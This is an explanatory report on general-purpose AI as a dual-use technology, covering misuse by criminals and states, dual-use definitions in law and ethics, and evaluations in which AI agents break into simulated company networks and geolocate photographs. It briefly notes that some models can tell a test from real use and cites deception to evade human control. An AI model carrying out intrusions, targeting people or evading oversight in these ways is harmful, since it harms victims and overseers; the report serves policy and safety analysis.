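# General-purpose AI as a dual-use technology: coding, negotiation and persuasion in criminal and military hands

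## What general-purpose models are and who misuses them

A general-purpose AI model is a computer program trained broadly enough to do many unrelated tasks, such as writing software, translating and holding a conversation. Businesses use these models to answer customers, draft documents and maintain code. The same abilities are useful to people who want to break into computer networks, defraud strangers, secretly sway public opinion or develop weapons. Since 2025, companies that run the models have published accounts of people trying to do all of these. How much the models help them is disputed. It depends a good deal on what those people lacked beforehand, and the evidence is uneven.

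Many earlier AI models were narrow, meaning that they did one job or a few very similar ones, such as ranking search results or playing chess. *General-purpose AI models*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, gives the example of a model that finds faults in components on a production line. The guide quotes the European Union's AI Act, which defines a general-purpose model as one that has "significant generality" and is "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks", however its maker sells it and whatever product it ends up in.

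### One training process, many abilities

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe how developers build such a model in the *International AI Safety Report*, in which more than 100 experts survey the research. The model is a neural network, made of a very large number of simple units joined by connections. Developers store the strength of each connection as a number, called a weight. In the first stage, pre-training, they feed the network billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the network makes a mistake. A language model's task is to predict the next fragment of a text. Pre-training takes weeks or months on at least tens of thousands of specialised chips, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

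The training examples come from across the internet, so they include program code, sales letters, political argument and people haggling over prices. As a network gets better at continuing these texts, whether a half-written program, a counter-offer or an appeal for money, it picks up some of the skill behind each. Developers then refine the model in a second stage called post-training. People rate the model's answers, and further training favours the kind they liked. For code and mathematics, where a program can check the answers, training rewards correct ones.

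Test scores suggest that the abilities rise together. The research organisation Epoch AI compared how models rank on different tests, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. The median correlation was 0.79 between tests in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 between tests in different categories. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, ran a factor analysis, a statistical method that looks for hidden common causes behind a set of scores, on recent models and twelve tests. One factor accounted for 74.5% of the variance that the tests had in common. Part of that share reflects release date, since newer models are better at nearly everything. When Zhu removed the effect of release date, the share fell by 14.9 percentage points. With the methods that fitted the data best, several factors predicted scores slightly better than one.

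Why this happens is less clear. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two possibilities. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who raises it improves everything at once. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and developers work on each of them because customers want them all. Test scores would look much the same either way. There is modest evidence for the second possibility, since several models from the developer Anthropic were strong at long computer tasks and weaker at vision and advanced mathematics, which matches where the company was known to focus.

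None of this evidence measures persuasion or bargaining directly. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which each tenfold increase in the computing power used for training made models about 1.8 percentage points more persuasive, so persuasiveness seems to grow with general capability. They also report that training a model on whether it had convinced people made it even more persuasive, so the ability seems to depend partly on what developers choose to train for.

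Whether coding, negotiation and persuasion are one ability or several makes only a limited difference to misuse. If they are one, a developer cannot offer coding without the others. If they are separate, it could leave one out, but customers pay for both good code and good prose. Developers can also filter the training data, though this works better for removing a broad field of knowledge than a narrow behaviour, because virology papers, for example, are easier to find and remove than everything that teaches a model to persuade.

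### From model to agent

A model by itself takes an input, produces an output and stops. An agent is a model set up to pursue a goal over many steps with little human involvement. Developers build one by adding software, known as scaffolding, that gives the model a memory, a web browser or control of a computer. The scaffolding also returns the result of each action so that the model can choose the next.

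Agents mostly change how much is left for the person to do. Someone who asks a chatbot for a program still has to run it, read the error message, work out what went wrong and ask again. An agent repeats those steps unattended, so the user needs less time and patience, and often doesn't need the knowledge that each intermediate step used to require. This applies equally to an accountant automating invoices and an intruder breaking into a network. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes people the company caught misusing its Claude models. In most of the cyber operations it covers, the model carried out or coordinated the work, while people set the targets and reviewed what the model had taken.

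### Access and safeguards

Most people use general-purpose models through a company's service. The model runs on the company's computers, and users send requests through an app or from their own software. The company can therefore see the requests, refuse some of them, change the model quickly and close accounts.

The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone can download them, run the model on their own machines and train it further. Bengio and colleagues list several benefits: researchers can study the model, small organisations can adapt it to a neglected language, and a hospital or law firm can keep its data in-house. But release is irreversible, because even if a hosting site takes the model down, which deters casual users, copies will still exist elsewhere. The developer cannot see what people do with those copies.

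People can also use a company's model without its consent. Some of the operators Anthropic caught used access keys stolen from legitimate customers. Stealing the weights themselves would be more serious, because the thief would have a leading model without a provider monitoring its use. According to Bengio and colleagues, nobody had publicly confirmed such a theft by December 2025.

A safeguard is any measure by which a model or its provider refuses, detects or stops misuse. Developers build some safeguards into the model by removing dangerous material from the training data or training the model to decline harmful requests. Other safeguards are part of the service around the model. The most important is the classifier, a separate program that scans requests and answers and flags or blocks the dangerous ones. Providers also watch accounts for suspicious patterns over time, and some limit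 riskier abilities to users whose identity and purpose they have checked, which is called vetted access.

Bengio and colleagues rate such filters as very effective at reducing misuse, though they increase computing costs and some attacks get past them. Overly strict filters can also obstruct legitimate security or medical research. Because every safeguard sometimes fails, developers use several layers. An open-weight model has fewer layers because the classifier and account checks are part of the hosted service, and users can undo much of the model's training to refuse requests.

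### Who the threat actors are

A threat actor is a person, group or state body that tries to use a system to cause harm. *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, which Britain's National Cyber Security Centre published in January 2024, sorts threat actors in computer crime and espionage into three tiers. The first is highly capable states, which have skilled staff and ample resources. The second is other capable states, organised crime groups and companies that sell to states, all of which are skilled but have some limits on resources. The third is less-skilled hackers for hire, opportunistic criminals and hacktivists (people who break into systems for a political cause), all of whom have novice skills and little money. The assessment's forecasts of how much AI would help each tier are out of date, but the tiers are still a reasonable guide to each kind of actor's skills and resources.

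State intelligence services usually have enough skill and money but are short of labour, because someone has to read stolen material before it is of any use. Anthropic reports that one espionage group used the model to organise hundreds of gigabytes of such material. Military contractors also have engineers and a budget. They probably lack specialists' time instead, or access to models if they work for a government that the leading developers will not serve.

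Organised criminals tend to know their trade but want more workers. Fraud is labour-intensive, and cross-border fraud also requires foreign languages. The NCSC noted in 2024 that models could already produce lures without the translation and spelling mistakes that used to give them away. Firms that sell surveillance have technical staff but must build and maintain products for many clients. Firms that sell influence need writing, which a model can produce cheaply, but they also need readers, and Bengio and colleagues point out that getting content in front of people often costs more than producing it.

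Lone individuals lack most of these things, especially skill, so a capable model could make the largest difference for them. Old estimates of the danger they pose also relied more on their incompetence than estimates for other groups did.

Almost everyone who misuses general-purpose models relies on models built by others. In *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* (May 2025), the NCSC judged that only highly capable states had the investment, data and expertise to exploit AI fully in advanced operations, and that most other groups would use or repurpose commercial and open-weight models. It also expected skilled criminals to sell AI tools as a service to unskilled ones, which makes the distinction between the two less clear.

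Anthropic now goes further, claiming that AI has "collapsed the labor and tooling gap" between state-backed operations and individuals, and that investigators can no longer infer from an operation's sophistication who is behind it. Its cases include individuals running campaigns against many victims, which shows that this can happen. But the company picked the cases for being remarkable, so they are poor evidence of how often it does. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) gives a more sober assessment, that AI is unlikely to change what hostile actors want but highly likely to make them faster and more efficient and let them work at a larger scale.

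### What each kind of evidence can show

Official statistics on the size of the problem are sparse. Bengio and colleagues found no comprehensive, reliable figures on harm from AI-generated content, and most of the evidence comes from databases of reported incidents. Victims of fraud often keep quiet out of embarrassment, and many could not say whether AI was involved. In one study, listeners mistook a cloned voice for the real speaker 80% of the time.

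Official figures and warnings also change at different rates. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reported on 3 November that the NCSC's head expected a surge in incidents, although experts had not yet seen exploitation rise to match the number of newly discovered flaws. Martin notes that the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, which includes Britain, had already warned in June that AI would transform both attack and defence within months. Forecasts also become outdated quickly. In May 2025 the NCSC thought fully automated advanced attacks were unlikely before 2027 and expected skilled people to stay involved throughout. Within sixteen months, Anthropic was describing campaigns in which people did little beyond choosing targets and checking results.

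Capability tests score a model on set tasks. They are repeatable, allow comparison between models, and can give warning before anyone is harmed. A score may be too high if the questions were in the model's training data, or if the model does well in a simplified laboratory setting but badly in a real network with defenders. It may be too low because results depend on how testers phrase the task and what tools they provide, and because some models can tell a test from real use. A failed test is therefore weak evidence that a model cannot do something. Even an accurate score does not show whether anyone is using the ability.

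Controlled trials come closer to measuring uplift, which is how much more a given actor can achieve with a model than with the next best means. Uplift is the quantity that matters most here. Researchers give some participants a model and others none, or a human partner, and compare the results. This comparison is useful because people judge their own gains badly. In one trial that Bengio and colleagues describe, experienced programmers believed an AI assistant was speeding them up on complex tasks when it had slowed them by 19%. The slowdown is specific to the models of that time, but the lesson about self-assessment still holds. Trials cannot reproduce a crime, because researchers cannot ethically use real victims, the tasks are short, and a paid volunteer reading a political message has less at stake than a voter or a target of extortion.

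Of the four, only company reports of disrupted misuse deal with real offenders at work, and the later sections on crime and military use rely heavily on them. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* describes how the company finds suspicious activity through its own detection tools, enforcement staff, outside partners and public sources, investigates it, attributes it where it can, and bans the accounts. The published cases leave out misuse that escaped detection, and also ordinary misuse, since Anthropic says the cases it publishes "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel. A count of banned accounts is better evidence than selected cases, and Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) summarises one. It reports that 67.3% of 832 accounts Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity in the year to March 2026 had used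 the model for offensive tooling. This figure still covers only accounts that one company caught.

Outsiders can seldom check the details. Combs, in *AI has been misused for biological weapons research, surveillance and cyber attacks*, points to a case in which Anthropic grew suspicious of a grant application for virus research partly because of the institution behind it, but did not name the institution. Readers therefore cannot judge whether the suspicion was fair. One exception is an espionage case in which Microsoft had separately described the method of theft two months before Anthropic published.

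Critics add that the firms have an interest in publishing alarming reports, which also advertise a powerful product. When Anthropic announced in November 2025 that a model had carried out 80 to 90% of a hacking campaign by itself, several independent experts doubted the account, as heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* reported. TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* accepted that the model had done much of the work; the dispute was over how far the company had understated the human role and whether the announcement was marketing. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, has objected to Anthropic's claims about a model it was withholding from the public. The company gave no comparison with existing security tools and no false-alarm rate, and withholding the model kept independent experts from testing the claims.

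Providers' reports of misuse are useful because only providers can see the requests people make while preparing a fraud or an intrusion. Police and security firms usually learn of an attack from its traces or its victims. If a provider didn't disclose what it saw, the information would stay inside the company. *AI Vendor Threat Research And Cybersecurity’s Cynicism Problem*, from the business consultancy Forrester, likens these disclosures to the threat warnings that companies in other industries have long exchanged, and complains that too many organisations disregard them. The reports also don't always make the models look effective. According to Bengio and colleagues, providers that investigated covert influence campaigns found little sign that people had shared the AI-written material widely.

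Both sides have a point. A provider is well placed to know that an account existed and made certain requests, but it has only a partial view when judging how much damage followed and whether the offender could have managed without the model. No provider can see what people do with an open-weight model on their own computers.

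## What "dual-use" means for a tool with no fixed purpose

Saying that someone has misused a model requires a line between proper and improper use. Technology that can be used either way is usually called "dual-use". In export law, the term means that an item has both civilian and military uses, while in research ethics it means that the item can do both good and harm.

These meanings can conflict. Defrauding pensioners is harmful but not military. Ten Holter and Wolf-Bauwens (2026), in *Dual-use, quantum technologies, and responsible innovation*, give the example of a brain scanner that checks service personnel for blast injuries, a military use that few people would object to. They argue that people often treat "military" as meaning "bad", and that nobody can judge a technology morally without knowing who is using it, for what purpose and whom it will affect.

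### How export law and research ethics identify an item

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2021) controls exports of items, including software, that "can be used for both civil and military purposes". Almost anything fits that description, so the regulation relies on a list that identifies items needing an export licence by their technical nature. The list includes lasers, sensors, computers and navigation equipment, according to EUR-Lex's official summary, *dual use export controls*. Unlisted items are controlled by their expected use. They need a licence if the authorities tell the exporter that they may be intended for certain purposes, such as nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or military use in a country under an arms embargo.

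Some software is classified by what its maker designed it to do. The regulation's cyber-surveillance category covers only items "specially designed" for watching people covertly, and according to a recital, network security products generally don't carry the same risk. Weapons software falls under a separate list, the *List of Defence-Related Products*, which covers software "specially designed or modified" for developing, producing or using military equipment.

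General-purpose models fit these rules badly, because their developers did not design them specially for surveillance or weapons. *Double-edged tech*, a 2024 brief from the think tank Centre for Future Generations, points out another difficulty, which is that the EU regulation leaves out software generally available to the public.

*Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge* describes how attention to dual use moved from technologies to research itself, as in an influential 2004 US report on biotechnology and terrorism. In research ethics, the "dual-use dilemma" is that the same piece of research can sometimes serve bad purposes as well as good ones. Even researchers with good intentions face this dilemma, because other people might misuse their results.

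A common definition of "dual-use", from the philosopher John Forge, is a technology with a good or at least harmless primary purpose and a harmful secondary use that its developers did not intend. *Is open robotics innovation a threat to international peace and security?* (2026) adopts this definition for robots. The definition works well for a crop sprayer, which has an obvious primary purpose. A general-purpose model has no primary purpose, since its developer sells it for nearly any lawful use. A harmful use of the model breaks the developer's rules, but it doesn't depart from a primary purpose as spraying poison on a crowd does.

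Nearly all research could do some harm, so US biosecurity advisers defined a smaller category, "dual-use research of concern". *Prevention of the Development or Use of Biological Weapons* describes this as life-science research that people can reasonably expect to yield something others could directly misapply, posing a significant threat to public health, agriculture, the environment or national security.

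### The "dual-use foundation model"

The Biden administration's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) applied the term to AI. "Foundation model" is another name for a general-purpose model. Under the order, a dual-use foundation model has broad training data, at least tens of billions of parameters (mostly weights) and uses in a wide range of contexts. Its training generally uses self-supervision, which means learning from raw data without human labels. It must also perform very well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the national economy or public health, or be easy to modify so that it does. The order gives three examples of such tasks:

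- making it much easier for non-experts to design or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- enabling powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting flaws in many kinds of target
- evading human control through deception

The order's definition covers several things that export law does not. A model can qualify because it is useful to criminals, even if it has no military use. It can also qualify whatever its developer intended, and even if the developer has tried to block the dangerous abilities. Including models with safeguards is sensible, given how easily users can undo an open-weight model's training to refuse. The deception example doesn't require a human wrongdoer, whereas export controls are designed for cases where somebody sends an item to somebody else.

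The definition's examples don't include persuasion or negotiation. CFG lists "public influence" among the order's reasons for calling models dual-use, but the definition mentions deception only as a way for a model to escape human control. The examples are not exhaustive, so a very persuasive model could still qualify if it posed a serious risk to security. The definition doesn't explain how to judge that risk.

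The U.S. AI Safety Institute's draft voluntary guidelines, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (NIST AI 800-1, 2025), repeat the definition but apply it more narrowly. They cover only deliberate misuse and marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds beyond what existing tools and information already allow. They note that smaller, specialised models can also do harm, although the definition's size requirement excludes them. They treat misuse risk as depending partly on the attacker's motives and resources and on society's defences. Two models with the same abilities could therefore both meet the definition but pose quite different risks, depending on who can get hold of them.

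President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. His own order of June 2026 uses the term "covered frontier model" and directs agencies to decide which models qualify through classified tests of their cyber abilities, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported in September that the administration had finalised the accompanying framework for testing models but not published it. In October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that it was still unknown which models the framework covered. The EU's AI Act regulates general-purpose models without calling them dual-use.

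### General-purpose technologies and weapons

A general-purpose technology spreads through an economy and improves many different activities. Hickey (2024), in *The GPT Dilemma*, uses the example of electricity, which also gave navies faster ships with better communications. "General-purpose" describes how broadly a technology is used, while "dual-use" describes the kinds of use, so a laser can be dual-use with only a handful of applications.

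Breadth is hard to measure. *A Case for Specialisation in Non-Human Entities* (2025) calls a system general if outside users can ask it to do many tasks. Counting its uses instead gives inconsistent results, because the same system looks broad if someone describes its use as "social media" and narrow if they describe it as predicting the next fragment of text.

*Dual-Use and Trustworthy?* cites Forge's distinction between purpose-built and improvised weapons. A general-purpose model is not a purpose-built weapon, but someone can use it as part of an improvised weapon or have it write code for a purpose-built one. If a contractor retrains the model to simulate military operations, the new version may fall under the military list, which includes software specially designed for such simulations. The original civilian model would stay off the list, even though the two versions share most of their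 weights.

### Four hard examples

Suppose a farmer asks a model for autopilot code for a crop drone. The drone has to hold a course, avoid obstacles and recognise what is below it. An armed group might want the same capabilities. If the group uses the farmer's code unchanged, the harm comes from the target and from what the drone carries, and neither appears in the code. In research ethics, the code would count as dual-use from the start. Under the EU's backup rule, an exporter of unlisted code might need a licence only after learning of a military use in an embargoed country. A request for a function that only a weapon would need is easier to judge, because the output itself shows the purpose.

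In an authorised security test, a company pays someone to break into its own network and report the weaknesses. An intruder looks for the same weaknesses in much the same way, but without permission. A tester who attacks the network the day after the contract ends may be committing a crime. An AI provider can see that a user claims to have permission, but it usually can't see the contract. A rule against all such work would mostly obstruct defenders.

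A debt-collection model negotiates by message with people who owe money, proposing instalments and setting deadlines. An extortion gang could use it to bargain with a victim. The messages might be almost identical, but the gang would be backing them with a threat instead of a legal claim. This case is less clear-cut than the security test because a lawful lender can also do harm, for instance by having the model lie about the consequences of a missed payment or press someone who is ill. The output and the target then make the use harmful, although the user is legitimate. None of these uses is military, and they probably fall below the level of harm in Executive Order 14110, so only the broad research-ethics meaning of "dual-use" clearly covers them.

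Translating a tender document looks the most innocent. A ministry publishes a request for electronic parts, and a supplier wants it translated. If the supplier is buying for a banned weapons programme, an accurate translation helps that programme a little. The translation would be the same for any supplier, so the harm depends entirely on the user and where the parts go. The EU regulation controls technical assistance, such as help with manufacturing a listed item, but translating a public notice is very different.

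The output is therefore a poor guide in most of these cases, even though it is what a provider sees best. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) describes a similar problem with whole categories of work. A "vulnerability assessment" can identify disaster victims who need help, migrants at a border or enemy targets. Because the same method, and even the same name, can be used in different settings, an innocuous description of a task proves little.

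### Where civilian and military uses become indistinguishable

Hickey, who wrote the paper while at OpenAI, examines the problem from governments' point of view. A country that adopts general-purpose models to raise productivity may also be strengthening its armed forces, and its rivals have to guess whether it is. If they guess wrong, they may respond to a threat that doesn't exist. He borrows the idea of distinguishability, meaning how easily other states can tell civilian from military use, and applies it to each stage of building and using a model. The table summarises his ratings and reasoning.

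| Stage | What an outsider examines | How easy it is to tell the uses apart | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Training data | Hard | Broad data suits both purposes, though the smaller sets that specialise a model reveal more |
| Inputs | Algorithms | Very hard | Developers keep the details secret, and model files are easy to move |
| Inputs | Computing power | Hard to moderate | Large data centres are visible, but the same chips have many civilian uses |
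| Model | Abilities | Harder as models improve | Companies and armies both want skills such as long-term planning |
| System | Software | Moderate | A program that plans deliveries can also plan military supplies |
| System | Hardware | Easy | Weapons are specialised, expensive to convert and often visible |
| Deployment | Products in use | Depends on how specialised they are | Civilian improvements may carry over to military products |

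The limits of military hardware can make a country's intentions believable, but a model that can adapt to new tasks offers no such reassurance. The American Aegis missile-defence system could stop short- and medium-range missiles but did poorly against longer-range ones. Hickey notes that in 2009 Vladimir Putin supported its deployment in the Black Sea because it would do little against Russian missiles and was plainly meant for Iran's.

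Hickey expects research to be among the hardest areas to control. Scientists and weapons engineers want much the same help with analysis, basic research has no fixed application, and governments dislike restricting it. He therefore considers limits on weapons more practical than limits on models.

Hickey also measures how far civilian progress carries over to military use, by dividing the percentage gain in military abilities by the percentage gain in civilian abilities that produced it. A 20% civilian gain that produced a 2% military gain would give a ratio of 0.1. The closer the ratio is to 1, the less a rival can treat civilian progress as harmless. Hickey thought it was low in July 2024, partly because armed forces had adopted so few models. That reason is weaker now because a presidential memorandum of June 2026 directs US national security agencies to make the most advanced models broadly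 available to their staff, according to the Congressional Research Service.

### How people divert civilian AI

In *Addressing the Risks that Civilian AI Poses to International Peace and Security*, Boulanin, Palayer and Ovink (2025) look at cases in which the diversion has already happened. Their Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) report draws on events with more than 200 experts. They define misuse as intentionally using a technology in a way its creators did not intend and would find undesirable or harmful, and give an example from each of three domains.

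In politics, someone released a fake recording just before Slovakia's 2023 election, while campaigning was legally banned, in which a pro-European candidate seemed to discuss electoral fraud. He lost, but whether the recording caused this is disputed, and nobody has firmly established that Russia was involved. In the cyber domain, criminals used Anthropic's Claude for data theft and extortion. In the physical domain, armed forces have used the navigation and tracking features of farming and photography drones. The manufacturer DJI says it opposes military use of its drones, but combatants in Ukraine have used them on a massive scale.

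These cases show that a maker's disapproval gives little protection once a product is on sale. They are weaker evidence about general-purpose models, because a drone's tracking feature does one job and only the extortion case clearly involved such a model. The definition of misuse also depends on the maker's wishes, so the same battlefield task is misuse if the product's maker forbids military use and ordinary use if the maker welcomes it.

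### Is everything dual-use?

If electricity is dual-use because it runs weapons factories, and a spreadsheet is dual-use because it can keep a gang's accounts, the label seems meaningless. One researcher in the survey *Dual use issues in the field of Natural Language Generation* made this complaint when asked about the harmful effects of text-generating systems.

The researcher called the question "ridiculous", arguing that only imagination limits the harm someone can do with matches, a hammer or a kitchen sink. The survey (2025) agrees that people can misuse anything, but replies that academics, as a privileged group, should still think about the effects of their work. That gives researchers a reason to care, but it doesn't explain how a language model differs from a hammer. Boulanin and colleagues make a similar concession about machetes and the Toyota pick-up trucks that ISIS favoured.

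One reply is that some harms are much worse than others. *Dual-use decision making* quotes a rough measure from the ethicists Miller and Selgelid: the probability of a bad outcome multiplied by its severity. *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (2025) argues that railways spread widely but had no destructive potential, that nuclear technology is destructive but relatively secure under government control, and that AI combines wide spread with the potential for substantial destruction. This understates the destructive potential of railways, which carried armies to war. Severity also doesn't distinguish an AI model from electricity, since a nuclear weapons plant needs power too.

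A clearer difference between AI and tools such as electricity or spreadsheets is that a model can supply some of the expertise its user lacks. A weapons plant with electricity still needs engineers, and a spreadsheet user still has to know how to break into a network. Boulanin and colleagues argue that AI has lowered the barrier to cyberattacks and influence operations, which once required skilled or well-resourced people. This matters less for a state that already employs the experts, although Boulanin and colleagues add that AI also lets people work at a much larger scale.

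The remaining reply concerns substitution, meaning how easily someone could get the same help elsewhere. The U.S. AI Safety Institute warns that bad actors may already have tools that suit them better than a model. Suppose a model raises the chance of a particular harm from 1% to 3%. The risk it adds is two percentage points multiplied by the severity of the harm. If another available tool would have raised the chance to 3% anyway, the model adds no risk. By this standard, translating the tender adds little risk because other translation software exists. Help with an intrusion adds more if the user couldn't otherwise find or afford a skilled hacker.

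When several models have the same ability, each developer can truthfully say that withdrawing its own model would change little, because users would switch to another. This can be true even if the models together have made the harm much more likely. The estimated effect on harm therefore depends on whether the comparison is with a world that lacks one model or a world that lacks all of them.

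## Programming ability, from ordinary software to intrusion and weapons code

Programming may let a model stand in for more kinds of expert than any other skill, because so much specialist work now consists of writing software. A security tester writes programs that probe a company's network, and an aerospace engineer writes the software that keeps a drone level in the wind. They need different background knowledge, but both spend much of the day writing, running and debugging code.

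### Why the skill carries over

Developers train models on this same routine, and agents follow it when they work. An experiment with civilian drones suggests how much the corrections help. In *AeroEval*, Astu, Rabha and Simmhan (2026) had language models turn written mission descriptions into drone programs. Valid code could still fly the drone somewhere the user did not intend, so the researchers checked both the program and its behaviour in a simulator. When a check failed, the model received a description of the problem and tried again. Success at 20 navigation tasks rose from 55% to 95%. In *Robot builds a robot's brain*, Burke (2025) had a model write all the code for a drone control station with little human input, including its mapping, mission planning and safety functions, and demonstrated it on a real drone in flight.

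Writing and running code also helps models with work that isn't programming. *Code-enabled language models can outperform reasoning models on diverse tasks* (2025) compares ordinary models with versions that are given two worked examples and can write and run small programs while they answer. On a language test called Typos, the average score rose from 52.3% to 70.2%, while models specially trained to reason scored 57.8%.

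It is less certain that learning to code makes a model better at thinking in general. *Code to Think, Think to Code* (2025), a survey, credits training on code with improvements in mathematics, planning and decision-making. *On Code-Induced Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) likewise cites work in which such training improved reasoning on non-programming tasks. But *Teaching LLM to Reason* (2025) warns that models may learn patterns that are useful only for code-like problems. The two models it examines were about 20% worse at predicting the results of small test cases than at writing the code, although a programmer who can write the code rarely gets those predictions wrong. This dispute matters fairly little for intrusion and drone guidance, because the work is itself programming.

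How far a model's programming skill carries over to intrusion and weapons work probably depends on how quickly and cheaply someone can test the result. An attempt to log in to a computer succeeds or fails within seconds, and a simulated drone flight takes a minute or two. A new engine or explosive needs a physical test, which is slow, expensive and sometimes dangerous, so a model cannot improve the design by testing hundreds of versions overnight.

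### Breaking into simulated networks

The longest series of public measurements comes from the AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests leading models before and after release. Its simpler tests are "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model must exploit a weakness in a computer system to retrieve a hidden item. No model could complete the expert-level exercises before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73% of the time, according to the institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

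Each exercise covers one skill, whereas a real intrusion links dozens of steps across several machines, so the institute also builds cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model has to work through on its own. The Decoder reports that one of them, The Last Ones, represents a company network of about 20 machines. A complete attack takes 32 steps, and the institute estimates that a person would need 20 hours. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 of the 32 steps on average, and the next best model completed 16.

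Conditions on this range favoured the models. The institute had deliberately left a route through the network, which had no active defenders and lacked common defensive tools. It also did not penalise models for actions that would set off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could at least attack small, weakly defended company systems once someone had given it network access. It could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended system.

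Failures on these ranges also need careful reading, because a newer version of a model or more computing power may reverse them. In April Mythos Preview could not complete a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. The AI Security Institute later reported that a newer version of the same model completed it in 3 of 10 attempts and finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10. The institute's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. Performance rose "log-linearly" with the computing power used during an attempt, so each doubling added roughly the same amount of progress. The researchers saw no sign of this levelling off, so a model that fails may simply have run out of computing budget.

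The institute then spent five months designing, building and securing a harder range called Zero Energy. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that the security firm SpecterOps helped build it and that the NCSC reviewed the design. The range represents a company that does sensitive commercial research. Its builders followed many standard defensive practices and did not deliberately leave a way in.

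On 1 December, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AI Security Institute, 2026) reported that two OpenAI models had broken into the range's network in every completed run, without human help. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. The slightly older GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its runs, with medians of 42.6 hours and $429. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, failed every time. The institute had expected the range to remain difficult for much longer. It also saw the successful models form hypotheses, run experiments and build their own tools, which no model had done on its ranges before.

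Some press coverage contrasted GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes, with the five months spent building the test. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) objects that this compares passing a test with building one, and doesn't show how long human attackers would take.

Zero Energy had better defences than The Last Ones, but the models still had several advantages:

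- The institute switched off the safeguards against hacking that OpenAI applies when it releases the models.
- The network had automated security controls but no staff watching for intruders and responding to them.
- A set-up error gave the models more access to internal systems than the institute had intended. They had no passwords, but they began roughly where an attacker would be after getting a first foothold.
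- The network was smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users. This also gave the models fewer possible ways in, so it is hard to say whom it helped.

The models had no internet access, which a real attacker would have. Because of the set-up error, the results are better evidence about taking over a network from inside than about getting in from outside. The institute plans to test the two separately.

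It does cite the result as support for OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical" for cyber ability, the highest level in the company's safety framework. A model meets OpenAI's definition of that level if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and develop working attacks on them without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target given only a general goal. Zero Energy is relevant to the second criterion, since the models had to find their own route.

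Evidence about real products is more mixed. The testing company Irregular sets models security objectives on real software and hardware, at four levels of difficulty. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports higher success rates for that model than for GPT-5.6 Sol at the first three levels: 63% against 14% on easy challenges, 30% against 15% on medium ones and 39% against 17% on hard ones. Neither model solved any challenge at the top level, "Elite". GPT-6 Astra did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, so how difficult a task is for people may be a poor guide to how difficult it is for a model.

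### Finding people

Until recently, intelligence and weapons work had received much less of this kind of testing. Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (September 2026) covers both. Intelligence targeting means identifying and locating a person or thing of interest. Anthropic argues that cost has protected most people from being targeted more than secrecy has. The information is often online or for sale, but an agency had to pay trained analysts to search it and connect the pieces.

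One test used invented social media posts from fictional protest movements in Mexico City and Kolkata. Models had to work out which accounts belonged to the same person and which people an investigator would care about. Mythos Preview did best. Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, roughly matched the leading models at linking accounts in the easy and medium cases but fell behind in the hard ones. A typical case contained 37,000 words, which would take an analyst about two and a half hours just to read. Mythos Preview delivered a full assessment in about 11 minutes. Because the invented posts were repetitive and somewhat unnatural, Anthropic treats the scores as a comparison between models, not a measure of how well they would do with real people.

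Another test used 6,000 photographs from Flickr. The models had to say where each one was taken, without searching the web or seeing the location data. For comparison, Anthropic used published results from GeoGuessr, a game in which players guess a location from street-level images.

| Model or group of players | Median error | Guesses within 1 km |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 37 km | 23.7% |
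| Mythos 5 | 47 km | 23.1% |
| GeoGuessr Champion Division (top 0.01% of players) | 151 km | no figure |
| GeoGuessr Master Division | 174 km | no figure |
| Opus 5 | 181 km | 18.0% |
| Sonnet 5 | 384 km | 9.9% |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 385 km | 16.7% |
| GeoGuessr Gold Division | 1,714 km | no figure |

The comparison with people is only rough, because GeoGuessr players could turn and move around within the scene, which gave them more information than a single photograph, while the Flickr pictures were more varied and often showed places away from roads. A median error of 37 km would narrow a search to a region, which is little use for finding someone's home. But nearly a quarter of Mythos Preview's guesses were within a kilometre, and a model has many chances to locate a person who has posted dozens of photographs.

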